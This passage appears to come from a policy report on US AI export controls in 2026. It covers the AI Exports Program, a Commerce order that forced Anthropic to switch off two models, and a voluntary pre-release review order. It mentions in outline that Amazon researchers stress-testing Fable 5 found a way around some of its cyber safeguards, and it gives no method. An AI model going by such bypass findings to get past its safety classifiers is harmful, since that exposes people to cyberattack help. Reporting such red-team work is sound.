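BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster explains that two parts of the old rule survive: a licence exception for chips that companies send abroad for manufacturing, and BIS's worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. BIS removed 4E091, and none of the main changes the firm lists replaces it. The claim of jurisdiction over weights trained abroad applied only to items in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

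The remaining controls for weights are the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's note, describes how BIS emphasised these controls on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. BIS warned in a policy statement that exporters might need a licence for chips if they knew that someone would use them to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another embargoed country. The statement concerned the chips used in training, and part 744 covers the finished weights only if they count as software or technology. BIS treated weights as technology when it wrote entry 4E091, which supports classifying them that way even though the entry is gone.

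On that reading, Alder's developer would probably need no licence today to send the weights to the Brazilian bank, and perhaps none to send them to an ordinary private company in China. It would need one if it knew that the recipient was a Chinese military intelligence body, or if BIS required one through an is-informed letter. Without such a letter, the number of operations used to train Alder no longer matters, and the developer's duties depend mainly on who receives the weights and what the developer knows about the recipient's plans.

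## The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, ten weeks after Commerce announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order directed Commerce to set up an American AI Exports Program, with the aims of spreading American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" and making other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. Officials have called the program the American SI Exports Program since the change of terminology in September 2026.

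The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that helps American companies sell abroad, runs the programme. The consortia it promotes may still need licences from BIS, which is also part of Commerce.

### What a package contains

The "stack" is the set of products that an AI service needs, from the chips to the application that a doctor or teacher uses. Companies apply in groups, and each consortium must be able to supply all five layers, although a customer may buy only some of them. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets these main conditions:

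| Layer | Contents | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks, cloud services | At least 51% US content by value |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | General or specialised AI models | Owner at least 51% American |
| Security | Protection for the models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
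| Applications | Software for a particular use, such as farming or healthcare | No supplier from a country of concern |

The countries of concern are a list in US law that includes China.

The hardware condition may be hard to meet because US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, and Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips. Suppose a package includes $100 million of hardware, of which $60 million pays for chips made in Taiwan. If Commerce counts none of the chips' value as American, US content is at most 40%. The 51% threshold is a strong preference rather than a fixed limit, because Commerce can still accept the package if it decides that doing so would serve the national interest.

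The ownership condition is looser for open-weight models. An American company may include a French open-weight model, for example, if it handles deployment, security and support itself. It may not include one from a Chinese developer, which rules out the best open-weight models.

In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply most of the hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country. A Japanese developer could provide the model in a package for Japan but not in one for Vietnam. Commerce calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises".

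### From the call to the first 33 consortia

The International Trade Administration (2025) asked for public comments on the programme in October 2025. Commerce announced the call for proposals on 16 March 2026 and accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June. This round was for "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer a package to many possible customers.

An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". The largest supplier by value in each layer must also be a member. In its proposal, the consortium must name at least one target market and the foreign competitors there, but it doesn't need to have a buyer. It must also explain who will build, own and operate any data centres, and which kinds of federal support it wants.

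Commerce decides on proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. It uses no scoring formula and sets no limit on the number of packages. Officials consider whether a proposal meets the programme's requirements, how far it would advance the order's aims, what national security risks it carries and how good its cybersecurity is. A proposal has a stronger case if a foreign buyer is choosing between American technology and a rival such as Chinese technology, and US officials could influence the choice. These criteria let officials treat markets differently, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell why one consortium succeeded and another did not.

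Commerce received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials told IANS that Commerce and the State Department were short of staff for this work. Commerce had intended to decide on each complete proposal within 60 days, so the last decisions would have come in late September. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November.

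Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, so some lead more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the security company Palo Alto Networks among them. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the package from Salesforce, a business software company. The package runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, and another product, Informatica, manages the data. Customers get AI agents that use Salesforce's xGen models or other companies' models. Salesforce qualified without making one of the leading frontier models.

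Stan adds that the government was reportedly about to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as American "national champions". Officials would then be promoting Anthropic's products to foreign governments while the Pentagon excluded those products as a supply chain risk.

### Government support, countries and sums

US commercial diplomats offer foreign governments and companies what Commerce calls a "menu" of the selected packages. They can introduce a consortium to foreign officials and argue for its bid. The consortium can also get priority for BIS licence reviews and federal financing.

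The order lists the financing tools by statute, and they belong to three existing agencies. The Export-Import Bank can provide loans and loan guarantees for American exports. The Development Finance Corporation can invest in projects abroad, guarantee credit and insure against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for technical assistance and feasibility studies. The Secretary of State chairs the group that coordinates this support.

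The order did not create a new fund, and each agency keeps its own lending standards. Selection does not guarantee a loan, a licence or a customer. Nor does it mean that any country has agreed to buy a package, so the 33 names are a poor guide to how much American AI the programme will export. Contracts may come sooner from "on-demand" consortia, which form around one specific deal and need to cover only the layers it requires. Applications for these were due to open on 30 November.

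The government has meanwhile negotiated larger deals directly. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports that on 23 November the department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, worth "tens of billions of dollars". Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. QAI's share alone is about twice the basic allowance of H100 chips that the Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country.

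The Qatar deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement does not present the deal as part of the exports programme. The deal's published terms cover chips and do not commit Qatar to using American models or applications.

### Standards and the models in a package

An AI export package can spread American standards without a treaty or a change in foreign law. Suppose a foreign health ministry buys one to manage patient records. The supplier sets up the access rules, activity logs and incident procedures to fit an American framework. Hospital staff learn to use them, and other software companies adapt their products to connect to the system. When the ministry buys its next system, officials may copy these specifications into the tender because everything else already follows them.

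The standards Commerce names in the call are about cybersecurity. Commerce considers whether a package would meet the aims of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risks, or NIST Special Publication 800-53B, which sets baseline protections for US federal systems. A consortium may use a comparable framework if that suits the market better. The consortium must also describe its privacy and security measures.

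Commerce sets no safety or capability requirement for the models themselves. The conditions specific to them are about ownership. A consortium doesn't have to test whether its model could help someone break into a network or build a weapon, and it doesn't have to show officials any test results. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, the models can be large general ones or more specialised. The call does not mention NIST's framework for managing the risks of AI systems.

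When Commerce wrote the call, it had few American rules for models to attach as conditions. Executive Order 14409 came two months later and only asks developers to cooperate. But Commerce could have made testing a condition of its support without a binding domestic law. Companies that want diplomats to help sell their products would probably accept some tests in return, and Commerce could still ask for them in later rounds. The programme currently exports mainly American computer security practice, although its founding order also promised to spread "governance models".

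The order also directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to examine foreign measures that make American products less competitive. A country that wanted its own safety tests for imported models might therefore face American pressure to drop or weaken them.

### Influence through adoption

William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that America's continued leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. The argument for this is largely that changing suppliers is slow and expensive once a ministry has trained its staff, moved its data and connected its other software to an American system. American companies then earn money from upgrades for years and spend some of it on research. Chinese suppliers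 lose the customer and the experience of serving it. The U.S. government also gains influence, because it can help or hinder the customer's access to newer technology.

The argument is most convincing when a country would otherwise have bought a Chinese system. If it would have bought the American one anyway, federal support changes little. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue regardless. Commerce's preference for contested markets partly addresses this, but the department may choose a package for any foreign market and doesn't require proof that government help would change the outcome.

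The strength of the tie also varies between layers. Replacing a data centre full of chips costs a great deal, and moving years of records to another system is difficult. Replacing a model can be much easier, since many applications can send the same requests to a different one. A customer could buy American chips and then run a free Chinese model on them. That possibility is the best argument for selling complete packages. On-demand deals, which may cover only hardware, could therefore bring in a lot of revenue but do little to spread American models.

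For the buyer, American influence means dependence. The Pentagon must make sure that no company can disable an AI system its troops rely on. A foreign government has the same interest in protecting the systems its hospitals or tax office rely on, but it has to worry about the US government as well as the supplier. Consortia address this concern, at least in their marketing. Armada (2026), which leads one of the selected packages, calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". But the call does not require a consortium to leave the customer with a working copy of the model or to promise that service will continue during a political dispute. Such a promise would make packages more attractive but would give up some of the leverage that the policy is meant to create.

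Critics can also object that the programme subsidises companies that need no help. Microsoft and IBM already have sales staff around the world and can borrow cheaply. The government can reply that foreign ministries often want political backing for a large purchase, and that smaller companies can join or lead a consortium. The size of any subsidy will depend on the loans and guarantees that agencies approve. Faster licensing costs the government less than loans and guarantees, but because BIS has limited staff, exporters outside the programme may wait longer.

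### Where promotion and licensing conflict

The more chips the government helps companies export, the more chances there are for diversion. A buyer might resell the hardware, or keep it and rent computing power to a Chinese company. A package run by an American cloud company carries less of this risk, because the operator can see who its customers are and close their accounts. That control also makes customers more dependent on the operator, so reducing the risk of diversion tends to strengthen the objection about dependence.

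On 15 November 2026, a day before Commerce named the consortia, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access to chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States both to the "global adoption of American technology" and to protecting sensitive technology. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies don't usually point this out about their own regulations, and it may reflect disagreement within the government about how tight the controls should be.

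BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered companies if they report to it. A consortium that wants to sell a data centre to an Indonesian company would therefore need a licence for the chips. If an American member owned the data centre and sold services from it, the exemption could apply. The rule thus favours the arrangement that leaves Indonesia more dependent, even though Indonesia might prefer to own the equipment.

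Priority review can shorten the wait for a licence without making approval more likely. Consortia may submit details of their products and destinations early, but BIS cannot fully judge the risk of diversion until it knows the customer, and a pre-set consortium often has no customer when it applies. A diplomat could therefore spend months recommending a package that BIS then refuses to license.

The government can also restrict a product after a customer has started to rely on it. In June 2026, five months before Commerce announced the consortia, its letter to Anthropic restricted foreign access to models already in use. Any ministry considering an American package would have reason to ask whether the model in it could be restricted too.

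## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later, and no court has decided whether it was lawful.

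### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked anything that looked like help with an attack. They also blocked many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic wanted a wide margin for error.

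The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had also approved the release. No law required that approval, since the review order President Trump had signed a week earlier was voluntary for developers.

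Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They were stress-testing the new model at the time, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises media reports that fears of unauthorised Chinese access also played a part.

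Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It took effect immediately and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

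Some alarm was reasonable, because anyone who got past all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the Amazon finding fell far short of this, because weaker models already on the market, including a Chinese one, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter on 14 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Commerce did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

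### Why Americans lost access too

The order restricted only foreign persons, so an American could legally have kept using Fable 5. The EAR treat as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, regardless of location. The order therefore covered a German student in Boston but not an American tourist in Berlin. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows a user's approximate location but not their citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

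Business customers made the problem harder. A large company may have thousands of employees under one contract, or may sell a product that sends its customers' requests to Fable 5. Anthropic would have needed every such company to check its staff and its users. Steptoe points out that the alternative was to obtain licences covering all the foreign nationals affected.

Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown certainly made the order impossible to ignore. Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for a few American partners by asking each organisation in turn about its staff. Even then, a bank or a power company would have had to take its foreign engineers off the work at once. Because the letter included criminal penalties and no grace period,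 most lawyers would probably have advised switching everything off.

Some of the people who lost access were helping to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when the order cut off its access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

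### The partial release and the lifting of controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. He eventually sent two more letters:

| Date | Addressed to | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
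| 26 June | Tom Brown, chief compute officer | No licence needed for listed partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| 30 June | Tom Brown | No licence needed | No licence needed |

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the first report of the letter, noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce had released the less guarded model first. That makes some sense, because officials can vet a list of named organisations but not the general public. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners at the government's request.

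Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that four days later he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model or to give foreign nationals access. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other American and foreign partners should receive it.

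By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic published four commitments to the government alongside the news:

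- Early access. For models that push forward the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- Warnings. Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards and share its intelligence on threats before publishing it.
- Research. Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
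- A common standard. Anthropic will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These promises appear in a company announcement and specify no amounts of computing power or minimum testing period. Anthropic presented them as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint work. None of them gives officials a veto, but a company that had to withdraw its best models because of a letter would find it hard to launch the next one over an official's objection. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, had argued on 16 June that the government was already licensing frontier models without admitting it. Lutnick lent this view some support in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, where he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze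 and approve Fable 5". Legally, though, the next developer still needs no approval unless Commerce writes to it.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging flaws in safeguards. The scale would rate a flaw by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could discover the method. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A shared scale could give officials a clearer basis for deciding when to act, if they accept one written largely by the companies it would apply to.

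### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows is-informed letters over the risk of diversion to military intelligence. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models.

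The power over emerging technologies is not tied to particular countries, but Congress set procedures for using it. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that they said the section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The military-intelligence provision works by private letter, without public notice, but covers a much narrower danger. Commerce seems to have combined the breadth of the first provision with the speed of the second, and it is doubtful whether the law allows this.

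Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was "plausible", though he called the facts murky. This is the most favourable independent reading of the government's position, and it depends on what counts as technology, what counts as an export and how broadly a rule about military intelligence can be interpreted.

### Whether a model is controlled technology

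ECRA defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". Information is therefore controlled because of what people can do with it. The drawings for a missile's guidance system, for example, are technology because an engineer needs them to build it. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not specify in his letter what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are necessary for.

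The government can answer that Claude's weights are necessary for its use because nobody can run it without them. BIS took the same view when it wrote ECCN 4E091, which was still formally in force in June 2026. Mayer Brown distinguishes controlling weights from controlling a model itself, which Commerce had never done before. The EAR's definition of technology does include "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

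The difference between a model's weights and its design looks thin. Together they make up the whole working model, and a court could reasonably treat them as the same thing. Commerce therefore has a good case that sending someone a copy of Mythos 5 would transfer technology, but it is much less clear that a customer who only uses the model receives any.

Rozenshtein has also suggested looking at the model's answers. If a reply contains information needed to develop a controlled item, the reply could itself be technology, and the user clearly receives it. This theory fits the danger best, because the answers are what an attacker wants. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Most replies from Fable 5 would not help anyone build a controlled item, so a licence requirement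 based on this theory would have to name the dangerous subjects.

The same essay identifies a possible defence for Anthropic in section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts widely disseminated software. This defence is weak on its own, since Anthropic let the public use the software but never gave them a copy. It is more useful as a reply to Commerce. If using Fable 5 over the internet counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had already offered it to hundreds of millions of people. Commerce would probably respond that customers had to accept Anthropic's terms, and that only a few had received Mythos 5.

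### Whether hosted access is an export

Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. It treated use through an API as a release, even though the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when, for example, a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer.

That reversed the position BIS had taken on cloud software in its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees even less than someone who glances at a machine, since the service never displays the weights, the design or the source code.

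Commerce can fairly say that these opinions predate general AI models. In 2014, a customer who used engineering software over the internet could do only what that program was built to do. A general model can explain, advise and write new code on almost any subject, so using one is more like consulting an expert. Under the EAR, a conversation with an expert has always counted as a possible release of technology. An agency may also change its position, especially when the facts have changed. But BIS had left the three opinions on its website, so companies had no warning that it no longer held those views.

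According to the essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, Commerce will probably also cite distillation, since Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers. Commerce could argue that giving a rival access to a model is nearly equivalent to giving it a copy if the rival can use that access to reproduce the model's abilities.

The essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, which engineers can sometimes do, though slowly and with difficulty. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation should not make answering questions a release. The comparison works best for foreign nationals inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But users abroad don't receive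 Fable 5's object code either.

Concern about distillation is also a poor explanation for the order. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to foreigners throughout, and outsiders can distil those too. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, and a foreign attacker gains most from a few good answers, which they can get without distilling the model.

A court would therefore probably have rejected the claim that every use of Fable 5 was an export, although judges are cautious in national security cases. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects this to cause particular trouble for BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security". The pending Remote Access Security Act would settle the question for controlled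 items.

The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. They have access to the technology itself, and giving a foreign engineer that access is probably a release. Commerce nevertheless exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 on 26 June, before it relented on public access to Fable 5, where its legal case was weaker. It evidently based these decisions on risk, and Anthropic already knew these employees.

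### Whether a rule on military intelligence can cover the world

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for civilians outside those countries, such as a nurse in Ottawa.

The government's best answer is the risk of diversion, because hostile users could easily evade a requirement limited to China and Russia. Chinese military intelligence might use a front company in Singapore or a stolen login in Canada, and neither Anthropic nor BIS could reliably detect it. Before the order, Anthropic had not barred anyone by nationality, and the models' hacking abilities were public knowledge. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the finding of a military-intelligence risk had a factual basis.

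But the provision lets BIS require a licence for specific exports, and an order that covers every foreign person is not specific. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, where they apply to particular buyers. The breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented. Lutnick also did not explain in his letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. If the possibility of diversion were enough, BIS could use section 744.22(b) to restrict any useful American product worldwide, and the list of countries would have little effect.

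A worldwide freeze might be defensible for a few days while officials find out how serious a flaw is. It becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because Anthropic could have blocked certain regions or checked business customers instead. After two weeks of talks, Commerce still required a licence for every foreign user of Fable 5.

Commerce had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list, once it identifies the technical features that concern it. OpenAI and Google could then also have seen whether the control applied to their models. Financial sanctions would have been no easier to use. The Treasury has restricted some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law bars controls on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may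 well qualify.

### Questions from Congress and claims of a political motive

Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked who had evaluated the models, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before sending the letter. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement and who would decide. The last two questions are the most practical for a developer, which needs to know the conditions in order to meet them.

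Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, faced similar questions at a House budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. That answers the objection for section 744.22(b), but it is a weaker answer for the power over emerging technologies, under which the four House members had found a duty to consult.

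Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about reports that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had prompted the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the original safeguards. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still leave too much risk on a very capable model. But a published assessment would have made Kessler's answer more convincing.

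Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government now sets major policies in private letters to single companies instead of in rules for everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that bypass the voluntary process, and that the industry now knows this. He expected more rules on frontier releases but said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

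The suspicion of a political motive comes mainly from Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company, and said Commerce could end it by explaining the threat and whether other developers' models posed the same one. The suspicion gained some weight in August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. But her ruling concerned the supply chain designation, not the export order, and in September the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's reasons for a parallel designation.

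Kessler's statement about the government's own evaluation comes closest to an official denial of retaliation. Other facts also count against retaliation. The warning came from an investor that profits when Anthropic does well. Officials negotiated with the company daily and lifted the controls within three weeks, and none of the published commitments required Anthropic to give up the limits that had angered the Pentagon. OpenAI also had to restrict a release, although at the government's request and without a licence order. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Haste explains most of what happened, though bad relations may have made officials quicker to issue a legal order than they would have been with another company.

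### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built the software on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal trial court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

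Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, and that use of a hosted model is not a release of technology. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That claim drew on the act's protection for informational materials, although Lutnick had not based his order on that act. Anthropic had good reason not to fight, because it needed Commerce's agreement to get its models back. It stayed out of the case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

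Legion's case would have been difficult even with strong arguments about hosted access. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. The same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had dismissed an earlier challenge to the export rules in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that it acted unfairly or explained itself badly.

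The court never decided these questions, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur, but only if someone continues the case. A small customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once its software works, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another laboratory without any ruling on whether the first one was legal.

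## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any licensing of AI models. The order invites developers to show the government their models most capable of hacking before anyone else outside the company gets them, and it sets no penalty for declining. Officials finished the detailed terms by the start of August and described them to a group of large companies, but they have refused to publish them.

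### The text of the order

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian systems. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order also calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

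Section 3 deals with the release of new models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The definition does not depend on training compute or on a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase follows a reference to the threshold, so it could mean that the director only sets the threshold. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes it to mean that the NSA also decides which models meet the threshold, which makes sense because the order gives that job to nobody else. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's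 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that an intelligence agency has the final say, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. The government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

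Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March. Officials could examine it from 30 January, though the order sets no minimum period. The order also doesn't regulate the date of public release, so under its text the developer could release the model to everyone on 2 March.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it adds that a government benchmark is what a mandatory system would need, so a later president or Congress could build on it.

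Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft's window for government access was reportedly 90 days, so the developer in the example above would have had to open the model to officials on 1 December. If competitors kept their pace, a three-month wait would have used up most of the roughly four-month lead that closed models had over open ones. The shorter window delays developers much less, but it also leaves testers less time to find problems and the developer less time to fix them.

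### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request five weeks before the framework was ready. It had planned to release the model to the public on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that this was "bad news" and that the company was working with the government towards general availability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes both Altman and OpenAI's announcement.

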